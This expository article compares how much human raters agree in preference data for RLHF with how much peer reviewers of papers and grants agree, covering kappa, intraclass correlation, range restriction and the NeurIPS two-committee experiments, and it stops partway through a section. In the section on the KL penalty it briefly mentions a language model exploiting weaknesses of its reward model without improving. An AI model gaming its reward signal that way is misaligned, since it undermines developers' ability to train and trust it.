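# How few human raters are enough for reliable preference data in alignment training

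## Human judgements in alignment training and in peer review

Preference data are records of people's choices between an AI model's answers. Developers use them to train language models to give answers that people like, and to decide which of two models is better. People often disagree about which answer is better, so anyone who pays for such data must decide how many people should judge each pair of answers and how many to hire in all. The same problem arose much earlier in peer review, where journals, conferences and funding bodies ask a handful of experts to judge each paper or proposal. Researchers have measured for decades how much those experts agree.

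A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, and a rater picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred the longer answer, and the label contains only that choice.

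In peer review, an editor sends a paper to three reviewers who work on its subject. Each reads it alone and returns a score, perhaps 7, 5 and 4 out of 10, and the editor then accepts or rejects the paper. The editor wants to know the quality of the paper, just as the developer wants to know the quality of the answers. But the judgements they receive also reflect each judge's habits and attention at the time. Comparing judges helps because a second judge brings different habits to the same item.

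A rater comparing two answers makes a relative choice, while a peer reviewer usually gives an absolute score. A severe reviewer, meaning one who scores everything low, lowers the score of every paper they review. Severity does not affect a choice between two answers, because the same person judges both. However, the choice alone may not show how much better the preferred answer was, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic let raters mark the strength of a preference, but then dropped the comparisons with the weakest mark and gave all the others equal weight.

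The judges also differ. Editors pick reviewers for their knowledge of the subject. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers through the online marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork, largely let them decide what "helpful" meant, and did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

The largest difference is probably how the judgements are used. In peer review, three reviews inform one decision about one paper. A preference label matters little for the two answers being compared. It becomes part of a training set, from which a model generalises to prompts that nobody labelled. One careless label among a hundred thousand does little harm, but a bias shared by many labels can affect every answer the trained model gives.

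### From choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn such choices into training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it among three kinds of training that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text: tuning on example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Preference tuning covers much of what no program can check, and Lambert describes it as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

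Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions and have it write two or more answers to each prompt, which people then compare. According to Liu and colleagues, developers ask for comparisons because ideal answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness no single correct answer exists, whereas most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but all 36 reflect one person's view of one prompt on one occasion, so a dataset can hold far more pairs than independent judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into the training data as if they were separate, their model overfitted in a single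 pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward. Engineers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a score. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the choices:

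P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the model puts A two points ahead, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater chose A and 2.13 when the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two rewards closer together.

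The formula uses only differences in reward. Adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves every probability unchanged, so pairwise data cannot fix the absolute level of a reward. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards until human-written demonstrations averaged zero.) Under the formula, more disagreement among raters also implies a smaller difference in reward. If four of five raters choose answer A, its best-fitting lead for that pair alone is ln(4), about 1.4 points. If three of five choose it, the lead is about 0.4. With one rater per pair, there is no split to learn from, and the best-fitting lead for the pair alone would be infinite. The lead stays finite mostly because the same model must also fit similar pairs on which somebody chose the other way.

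In the last step the reward model takes the place of the people. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the language model near its starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

reward − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model)

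where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, the model may drift a long way and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without getting any better. Teams go round this loop many times. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week on fresh choices. Direct preference optimisation, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives from the same two formulas, trains the language model on the human choices directly and skips the separate reward model.

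### Raters per item and the rater pool

The number of raters in a dataset can mean the number of raters per item, K, or the size of the rater pool, which is all the different people who contributed. If 20 people share 100,000 preference pairs equally and one person labels each pair, K is one and the rater pool is 20, with each person labelling 5,000 pairs.

K, the number of raters per pair, determines how far anyone can trust the label on a particular pair. With K = 1, an accidental click looks the same as a considered choice, while five votes on the same pair would usually outvote the mistake. The rater pool affects a different kind of error. Suppose 12 of the 20 raters like long answers just for their length, while most of the model's future users do not. Another 100,000 pairs from the same 20 people will reflect that preference in the same proportion. Raising K within that pool can increase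 the bias. On pairs where length settles the choice, a single rater picks the longer answer 60% of the time, and a majority of five raters from the same 20 picks it about 70% of the time.

For the same money, five people could judge each of 20,000 pairs, which raises K to five and leaves the pool at 20 people. Or 5,000 people could label 20 pairs each, which leaves K at one and makes the pool 250 times larger. Peer review usually has a higher K and a larger pool. A conference with 10,000 submissions, three reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer needs 6,000 reviewers, so no one person's taste shapes the programme, although each paper still depends on which three reviewers it happens to get.

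The 20-person dataset is not a caricature: Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of their crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the statistics behind K. Let p* be the probability that a random member of some population would choose answer B over answer A. If a developer draws m people at random from that population and asks each once, the share who choose B varies around p* with variance p*(1 − p*)/m, so more people per pair give a better estimate. But this holds only if every label comes from a fresh draw from the population. A developer who keeps asking the same 20 people gets closer to the average of those 20, whatever the rest of the population thinks.

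If every pair has only one rater (K = 1), a developer cannot measure agreement, because that requires two people to rate the same pair. To measure it, the developer has to send at least a sample of the pairs to a second rater.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is simple to understand, but it is easily inflated. Two raters who choose between two options by tossing a coin agree half the time, and two who nearly always say "reject" agree nearly always, whether or not they read the papers.

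Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out the part that chance would supply:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the agreement to expect if each rater gave out the same proportion of each verdict as before but without regard to the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative below that. Here are two imaginary reviewers of the same 100 papers:

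| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **A rejects** | 7 | 85 | 92 |
| **Total** | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 86 papers out of 100. Since each rejects 92%, by chance they would both reject 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6% of the papers and both accept 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.6%, which makes P_e about 85.3%. Kappa is then (0.860 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.05. The reviewers agree that most papers should be rejected, but they have almost no agreement on which to accept. Of the 15 papers that at least one of them accepted, both accepted only one. If each had accepted half the papers and they had still agreed on 86, kappa would be 0.72.

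Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found the same thing in real data when three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. Observed agreement on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities was 84.2%, but kappa was 0.042. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals, and one evaluator put all 57 in that category. Agreement on whether a trial was of good quality was only slightly higher, at 87.1%, yet kappa was 0.735.

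Zec and colleagues regard this as a defect of kappa and recommend another coefficient, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.881 on the question about randomisation. *Measuring agreement among several raters* treats the problem as one that all kappa-like measures share. The objection is reasonable when one category really is rare and the raters can tell it apart. In the table above, though, the low kappa correctly reflects what matters to an editor, which is that the two reviewers would publish almost entirely different papers. The dispute hardly matters for preference pairs. If the developer shuffles which answer appears first, each position wins about half the time, so P_e is close to 0.5 and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. Raw agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of about 0.46.

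Kappa is also easy to misread as a percentage of items. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) explains its average kappa of 0.17 as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would predict. A kappa of 0.17 means that agreement covers 17% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, the reviewers agree 8.5 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

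Cohen's version needs two raters who both judged every item, and few preference datasets look like that. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters, gaps where somebody skipped an item, and scores as well as categories. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. With numerical scores, the disagreement between a 7 and a 3 can count for more than that between a 7 and a 6. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it is also about 0.05 for the table above.

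For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which *Intraclass correlation* describes in general terms as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. With raters and items, that means

ICC = variance between items / total variance

Suppose individual reviewers' scores have a variance of 3, and real differences between papers contribute 1 of that. The ICC is the papers' share of the variance, 1/3, and the other two thirds has nothing to do with the papers. For one rater's scores, this share is called single-rater reliability. Panel reliability is the same share for the average of several raters' scores. It is higher because averaging shrinks the variance that comes from the raters and leaves the variance that comes from the papers.

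An ICC depends on the items being rated as much as on the raters. If the same reviewers score only the papers that survived a first cut, and the variance between papers therefore falls from 1 to 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, even though the reviewers are no worse. This effect, called range restriction, makes ICCs from different pools of papers or answers hard to compare.

An ICC also differs from an ordinary correlation. If one reviewer scores three papers 4, 6 and 8, and another scores them 3, 5 and 7, the ordinary correlation is 1. The simplest of the several versions of the ICC is 0.88, because it counts the second reviewer's consistently lower scores as disagreement. Bornmann and colleagues point out that the two coefficients are equal only when the raters' scores have the same mean and variance, and that otherwise the ordinary correlation makes reviewers look more reliable than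 they are.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

All of these coefficients measure whether raters agree with one another, not whether they are right. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement with another rater "reliability". Preference data seldom come with a gold standard, so it is tempting to infer accuracy from agreement between raters.

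Suppose every pair has a right answer and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right, which happens with probability p², or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². So

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and, for raters who do better than a coin,

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which implies that each label was correct with a probability p of about 0.84, or that roughly one label in six was wrong. Bai and colleagues report 63% agreement, which implies a p of about 0.76, or roughly one wrong label in four.

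That second figure needs some care, since it compares Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers, and the two groups need not be equally good. Wu, Lawhern and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation*, give the relation for unequal error rates e1 and e2, which they use to combine computer classifiers of brain signals:

agreement = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2 × e1 × e2

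The same algebra applies to people. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, 63% agreement between them and the crowdworkers would mean the crowdworkers were right about 69% of the time.

The reasoning here assumes that errors are independent, that all items are equally hard and that a right answer exists. None of these assumptions is safe. Wu and colleagues could write e1 × e2 because they assumed independence, but in general that product must be replaced by the share of items on which both raters are wrong. With 73% agreement and independent errors, both are wrong on about 2.6% of pairs. If the same feature fools both of them on 10% of pairs, agreement can still be 73%, but accuracy falls to about 77%. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that annotators' mistakes can be correlated.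 Bai and colleagues saw this when their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Two raters who never click the link will agree, and both will be wrong. Adding more raters who do not click will not remove this systematic error, though random error, which has no consistent direction, does cancel out over many judgements.

Items also differ in difficulty. If 46% of the pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and raters guess at random on the other 54%, agreement is 46% + 27% = 73%, exactly as before, but accuracy is also 73%, well short of 84%. This is the lowest accuracy possible at that level of agreement, provided that errors are independent within each pair and that raters do no worse than chance on any of them. If p is the chance that a rater judges a given pair correctly, and x = 2p − 1, then agreement determines the average of x², while accuracy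 depends on the average of x. Because x lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of x² and at most the square root of that average. Agreement of 73% therefore means accuracy between 73% and 84%, and agreement of 63% means accuracy between 63% and 76%. The formula gives the top of each range. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also proves that when most pairs are close calls, the labels of a careful annotator and a careless one look statistically alike, so an employer needs to audit many labels to tell the two apart.

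The assumption of a right answer is the hardest to defend. It is reasonable for the question about the South African president, but much less so for a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach. That request is one of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues print, and their labellers classed about 57% of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming. Suppose 84% of people firmly prefer one of two such stories and 16% just as firmly prefer the other. Two people drawn at random will agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, the same rate as before, even though no label is wrong. Agreement between different people therefore cannot distinguish firm differences in taste from independent slips, but asking the same person twice might. Raters who make independent slips will contradict themselves on 27% of the pairs they see again, while raters with firm tastes will repeat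 every choice.

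## How far peer reviewers agree

Two experts who review the same paper or grant proposal agree only slightly more than expected by chance. In most large studies, real differences between the papers or proposals account for a third or less of the variation in individual reviewers' scores, which means a single-rater reliability of roughly 0.15 to 0.35.

### Journal manuscripts

The broadest evidence on journals comes from Bornmann and colleagues, who pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Average single-rater reliability was 0.23 under a fixed-effects model, which assumes that the true value is the same in every study and so gives the largest studies most of the weight. It was 0.34 under a random-effects model, which assumes that the true value differs between studies and gives small studies more weight. The results varied far more than sampling error would produce, which favours the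 random-effects model.

Still, the averages differ because larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500. They attribute this to publication bias, in which journals publish small studies that find high agreement but accept those that find low agreement only if the sample is large. If they are right, 0.34 is probably too high.

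One step in the analysis had the opposite effect, lowering these averages. Nine of the 44 coefficients were ordinary correlations between two reviewers, and Bornmann and colleagues squared them to put them on the same scale as the intraclass correlations. But a correlation between two reviewers' scores already estimates single-rater reliability, so a correlation of 0.4 was counted as a reliability of 0.16.

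Another 26 coefficients were kappas, which averaged 0.17. For the other coefficients, the discipline, the decade and hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no detectable difference to agreement. Studies that didn't describe the reviewers' rating scale reported higher agreement, which Bornmann and colleagues read as a sign of poor quality. They conclude that studies reporting high agreement deserve less trust than those reporting low agreement.

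### Grant proposals

Grant reviewers don't agree any more closely. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) collected single-rater values from several funders and added a new estimate for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Norwegian row below comes from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 89,000 reviews.

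| Funder or review body | Proposals | Range of quality | Single-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | full | 0.18–0.37 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | top 78% | 0.15–0.17 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 260 | full | 0.14–0.41 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | full | 0.26 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | full | 0.18–0.29 |
| NIH, real reviews | 2,076 | full | 0.34 |
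| NIH, mock reviews | 25 | about the top 18% | 0.00–0.08 |

The National Science Foundation figures come from an experiment that Cole, Cole and Simon published in 1981. They took 150 proposals that the foundation had recently decided on, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics), and sent them to new reviewers. The new average scores correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.66. If the foundation had funded the top half in each field by the new averages, a quarter of its decisions would have flipped. Since a lottery would have flipped half, Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on its merits and its author, and half on which reviewers it happens to get.

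Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected to the word "reversal" because nobody had made a second set of funding decisions. The foundation's officers also say they rely heavily on the reviewers' comments as well as the scores. Harnad argued that the count of flipped decisions only restates the correlation more dramatically, and the arithmetic supports him. If both sets of averages follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.60 to 0.66, between 27% and 30% of proposals will fall in the top half of one set and the bottom half of the other, slightly more than Cole and colleagues found.

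The correlation in turn follows from the reliability of single reviewers. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993) puts this reliability at 0.32 to 0.34 for solid-state physics. With nearly four reviewers behind each average, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.65, and the actual correlation was 0.62. The reliability of a third, the correlation of 0.62 and the reversal of a quarter of decisions are different measures of agreement in the same scores.

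Economics had the highest reliability of the three fields, at 0.36 to 0.37. In *Refereeing and Peer Review*, Garfield (1993) lists the finding that physicists agreed no more than economists among the study's most surprising results.

### A reliability of zero

In 2018 Pier and colleagues published the most discouraging result in this literature. They reproduced the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals, all of which the NIH had funded, some only after a revision. The estimated reliability of the reviewers' 83 scores was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Others have since cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

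*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), by the same team, found that discussion made reviewers agree more with their own panel but not with other panels discussing the same proposals. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels, slightly worse than chance.

Erosheva and colleagues replied that a reliability of zero among 25 funded proposals is weak evidence about peer review in general. They analyzed the scores that reviewers gave, before any discussion, to a random sample of 2,076 applications from the whole range that the NIH receives. Single-rater reliability was 0.34, and the reliability of three reviewers' average score was 0.61. A set of 72 proposals from the American Institute of Biological Sciences gave almost the same values, 0.37 and 0.64. When they discarded the weakest proposals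 step by step, the estimate dropped to zero in both datasets once only about the top 70% remained.

The reason is range restriction. Call the variance between proposals V_items and the rest of the variance in single scores V_raters. Averaging divides only V_raters, so

reliability of an average of n raters = V_items / (V_items + V_raters / n)

With n = 1, this is single-rater reliability.

If the total variance of the NIH scores is set to 1, V_items is 0.34 and V_raters is 0.66. A single reviewer's score then has a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.66 / 3), or 0.61. Discarding the weakest proposals shrinks V_items but leaves V_raters roughly unchanged, and both reliabilities approach zero as V_items does.

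That explains why reliability falls, but it does not by itself explain why it falls to zero among the top 70% of proposals. If quality follows a bell curve, removing the truly worst 30% would roughly halve V_items, to 0.17, and single-rater reliability would still be about 0.20. Erosheva and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they ranked the proposals by the same scores whose reliability they were estimating. A proposal could therefore stay in or drop out because its three reviewers happened to be generous or harsh. Selecting this way narrowed the spread of average scores by reducing differences in both quality and luck, so the reliability estimate came out too low and exaggerated a real effect.

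The Norwegian data show this without any such ranking. Reviewers for one funder, the Foundation Dam, disagreed the least, with scores an average of 0.54 points from the mean on a seven-point scale. Yet their single-rater reliability was the lowest of the four funders, at 0.18. Hesselberg and colleagues explain that Dam's scores had the narrowest spread, so reviewers had little difference between applications to detect. Reviewers at the Kavli Trust disagreed by nearly twice as many points, but their reliability was higher, at 0.26, because the scores varied more.

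This may also explain an apparent exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts who judged proposals for a European Union research programme, and suggests that the proposals' high quality was part of the reason. If nearly all the proposals are good, reviewers will give them similar scores even if they disagree about which is best.

Developers who collect preference data often ask people to compare two answers from the same model, and these may be about equally good. Low agreement on such pairs does not show that the raters are careless, since they might agree well on a mixture of good and terrible answers. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee ask researchers to at least attach the word "local" to any reliability estimate from a narrow range. This would be sensible for preference data too.

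### Why few raters can produce a false zero

An estimate can also be zero by bad luck when the true value is positive, and this happens more easily with two or three raters per item. Nobody observes V_items directly. Analysts start from the variance of the proposals' average scores, which contains V_items plus the reviewers' errors that averaging has not removed:

estimate of V_items = variance of the averages − (V_raters / n)

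They estimate V_raters from how much reviewers of the same proposal differ. When the subtraction gives a negative number, the standard methods replace it with zero, because a variance cannot be negative.

Erosheva and colleagues give an example with 55 proposals and three reviewers each, where the true V_items is 0.015 and the true V_raters is 0.386. The reviewers' errors add 0.386 / 3 = 0.129 to the variance of the averages, which should be about 0.144. In a sample of 55, the standard deviation of that figure is about 0.028. If it comes out one standard deviation low, at 0.116, subtracting 0.129 gives a negative number, and the software reports a reliability of exactly zero. Roughly a third of such studies would end this way. With thirty reviewers per proposal, the errors would add only 0.013, and a result one standard deviation low would still give a positive estimate.

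Range restriction and chance can explain the zero reliability in Pier and colleagues' study, but only if the original selection was good or revision had made the proposals more alike. If their reviewers were as reliable as real NIH reviewers, and the 25 proposals came from a top 18% that the NIH had identified perfectly, single-rater reliability would be about 0.10. That is inside the reported interval, and a study of this size would produce an estimate of exactly zero about one time in five. If the NIH had instead selected proposals by the average of three ordinary reviewers, some weaker ones would have been included. The wider range would raise reliability to about 0.21, and a zero would occur only about one time in twenty. The study is therefore weak evidence that peer review as a whole is arbitrary, but better evidence that a handful of reviewers cannot rank proposals that are all strong.

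### Two committees for the same paper

Reliability describes scores rather than the decisions authors care about. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both experiments.

In 2014 the two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Committees that accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%. The second committee rejected about half (49.5%) of the papers that the first accepted. These estimates are uncertain because the sample is small. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) puts the expected share of accepted papers that would survive a second review between 38% and 64%, compared with 25% by chance.

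The 2021 experiment covered 882 papers, and the reviewers did not know about it. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted and accepted 14.9% of those that the other rejected. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier since 2014, although the conference had grown more than fivefold and many researchers believed that the noise had increased.

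They describe the 2021 result as a 35% improvement on chance, which is Cohen's kappa (1 − 0.230/0.351 ≈ 0.345). The true agreement on decisions may be slightly lower, since 118 of the 882 papers count as agreement only because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, compared with 38.7% expected by chance, and kappa is 0.31, the same as in 2014.

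Both values are well above the average kappa of 0.17 for journal reviewers. This is expected, because each NeurIPS decision draws on at least three reviews and an area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends a decision. Individual NeurIPS reviewers seem about as reliable as reviewers elsewhere. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred, which implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.3 if each average contains three scores. The correlation afterwards was 0.586, so the replies and discussions barely increased agreement.

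Some of the splits were on papers whose area chairs had marked the decision as one that could go the other way. Counting these as agreement lowers the rate of splits from 23.0% to 16.0%. When the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, the leaders called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and said the other committee had been right in 7%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions, so even when three or four people all agree, another three or four may unanimously disagree with them.

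### Agreement at the top

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if NeurIPS had been more or less selective. The conference presents most accepted papers as posters and picks a few for talks or short "spotlight" presentations.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Committees split | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
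| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.8% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except borderline posters | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Borderline rejections added | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Toward the top of the table, the committees split on fewer papers because both reject nearly everything, but their choices of which papers to accept become more arbitrary. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and spotlights and the other chose 25. They had three in common, when chance would have produced about one. Accepting more papers than the conference did would not make the choices more arbitrary, as the improvement on chance stays at 35%.

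One reason is that a higher bar leaves a larger share of the accepted papers just above it, where a slightly harsher reviewer would have led to their rejection. The choice of talks also depends on things other than quality scores, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience, and people may disagree more about that.

Other studies also find that reviewers agree less about the best work. In the journals that Cicchetti examined, reviewers agreed on 70% to 78% of rejections but only 44% to 66% of acceptances. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications and 33% to 35% of the best ones. Part of this gap arises because reviewers agree by chance more often on the more common verdict. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must score everything from terrible to excellent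 may also put their effort into weeding out the terrible, and might separate the best more finely if asked to do only that. One way to ask is to have them compare two strong proposals directly, and most preference data also come from direct comparisons.

More recent research uses the NeurIPS results as a benchmark for automated reviewers. In *APRES* (2026), language models rated papers, and each model's top-rated quarter counted as accepted. The models' decisions were more consistent than those of the human committees in 2014 and 2021. This is unsurprising, especially between two runs of the same model, since a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, and it does not show that the models chose better papers.

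### The case for disagreement

Some researchers don't consider low agreement a failing. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who argued that too much agreement is a sign that the editor has picked reviewers so similar that some are redundant. They also cite Liv Langfeldt's view that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent, because it represents a wide range of opinion about what good research is. An editor who picks one generalist and one specialist will probably see lower agreement, but may still make better decisions. Harnad calls some disagreement essential to science. Jonathan Cole, who helped run the National Science Foundation experiment, told Garfield that its reviewers had differed on rational grounds, such as how important they thought a subject was or whether they trusted the methods.

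Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that specialists chosen for a particular application would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice more points to dispute, although the funders may also have sent them the hardest applications. At NeurIPS, the two committees disagreed on some papers because one had found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

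Hesselberg and colleagues accept that reviewers can disagree for legitimate reasons, but point out that this still makes decisions unstable. If a different set of equally good reviewers would reverse the outcome, the applicant's success depends on who happens to be chosen. In a commentary on Cicchetti's article, one of the researchers behind the National Science Foundation experiment argues that asking more reviewers would bring the average closer to the opinion of the whole field, but would not necessarily improve the decision. Unconventional work might never get published if it needed the approval of a majority.

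The value of disagreement depends a good deal on how it is used. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 8, 7 and 3, and the third explains that the main proof is wrong. An editor who reads the reviews and checks the proof will reject the paper, but one who only counts votes will accept it. Preference data usually record which answer a rater chose but not why. If a developer recruits raters with different expertise and then takes the majority vote, a rater who is the only one of three to know enough to see that an answer is false will be outvoted.

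## What makes one reviewer's judgement differ from another's

When one reviewer gives a paper a 7 and another gives it a 4, the second may mark everything down, may dislike that kind of work, or may have read the paper in a hurry. Statisticians separate these possibilities by treating a score as a sum:

score = overall average + item quality + severity + rater-specific taste + occasion noise

Item quality is whatever raters in general see in the item. Severity is a rater's habit of scoring everything high or low, and it is negative for a harsh rater. Rater-specific taste is a stable leaning towards particular items that other raters do not share. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgement of the same item at different times.

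Suppose reviewer A gives three papers 8, 6 and 4, and reviewer B gives them 6, 3 and 3. B's scores are two points lower on average, so B is probably more severe. A single shared paper could not have shown this, because B might just have disliked that paper. Adding two points to each of B's scores gives 8, 5 and 5. The reviewers now agree about the first paper, but B rates the second lower than A does and the third higher. To find out why, an editor would have to ask B to score those two papers again after forgetting the first scores. If B gives 3 and 3 again, the difference is probably taste. If B gives 4 and 2, adding two points produces A's scores, and the earlier difference looks like occasion noise.

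So it takes several raters per item to isolate quality, several items per rater to isolate severity, and repeated judgements to tell taste from noise. The general method is called generalisability theory, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives its formula for test scores. Applied to n raters who each judge every item m times, and leaving severity aside, it becomes

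reliability = V_quality / (V_quality + V_taste / n + V_noise / (n × m))

where each V is a variance. Adding raters shrinks both taste and noise, while asking the same raters again shrinks only the noise. If taste and noise each have half the variance of quality, one rater has a reliability of 0.50. Asking that rater twice raises it to 0.57, and asking a second rater instead raises it to 0.67.

In most datasets, no reviewer judges the same item twice. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes that in automated essay scoring, an analyst with one observation per combination cannot separate the most specific effect from pure error. For reviewers, this means that taste cannot be separated from occasion noise.

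### The 2014 NeurIPS scores

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, used a model of this kind to correct for severe and lenient reviewers. The conference had made such corrections since at least 2002, and area chairs saw the corrected scores next to the original ones. *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014) sets out the 2014 version:

y = f + b + e

Here y is one reviewer's score for one paper, f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is the reviewer's severity, and e is the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. These unknowns far outnumber the scores, so Cortes and Lawrence assumed that f, b and e each follow a bell curve. That left only the average score and three variances to estimate from about 6,000 reviews. Two reviewers' scores for the same paper share only f, so how much they rise and fall together gives the variance of f.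 One reviewer's scores for different papers share only b, which gives the variance of b in the same way. The remaining variance in the scores is the variance of e.

*A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2021) reports fitted variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for particular opinion. Severity therefore made up only 9% of the variance in scores. On the conference's ten-point scale, a typical reviewer was about half a point too harsh or too lenient overall, but differed from the shared view of a given paper by about 1.1 points. Removing severity completely would have raised single-rater reliability only from 0.46 (1.28 / 2.79) to 0.50 (1.28 / 2.55).

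Nobody could have completely removed the differences in severity, because each reviewer scored only about four papers. The average of a reviewer's particular opinions on four papers has a variance of 1.27 / 4 = 0.32, more than the 0.24 variance of severity. If a reviewer's four scores average one point below what the papers deserve, the best estimate of that reviewer's severity is only 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.32), or about 0.43 points. The rest is probably because the reviewer happened to get papers they particularly disliked. With the same one-point gap over a hundred papers, the estimate would be 0.95 points.

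The 2014 post describes e as subjective quality and suggests that it comes from differences in expertise or perspective. But no reviewer scored the same paper twice from scratch, so e also includes occasion noise, which is the variation in one reviewer's scores for the same paper at different times. The figure of 1.27 is therefore an upper limit on the variance due to taste.

### Testing the model on the second committee

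Lawrence concludes from these variances that a score is roughly half objective and half subjective. According to the slides, the two-committee experiment supports this, because the committees' scores had a correlation of roughly 50%.

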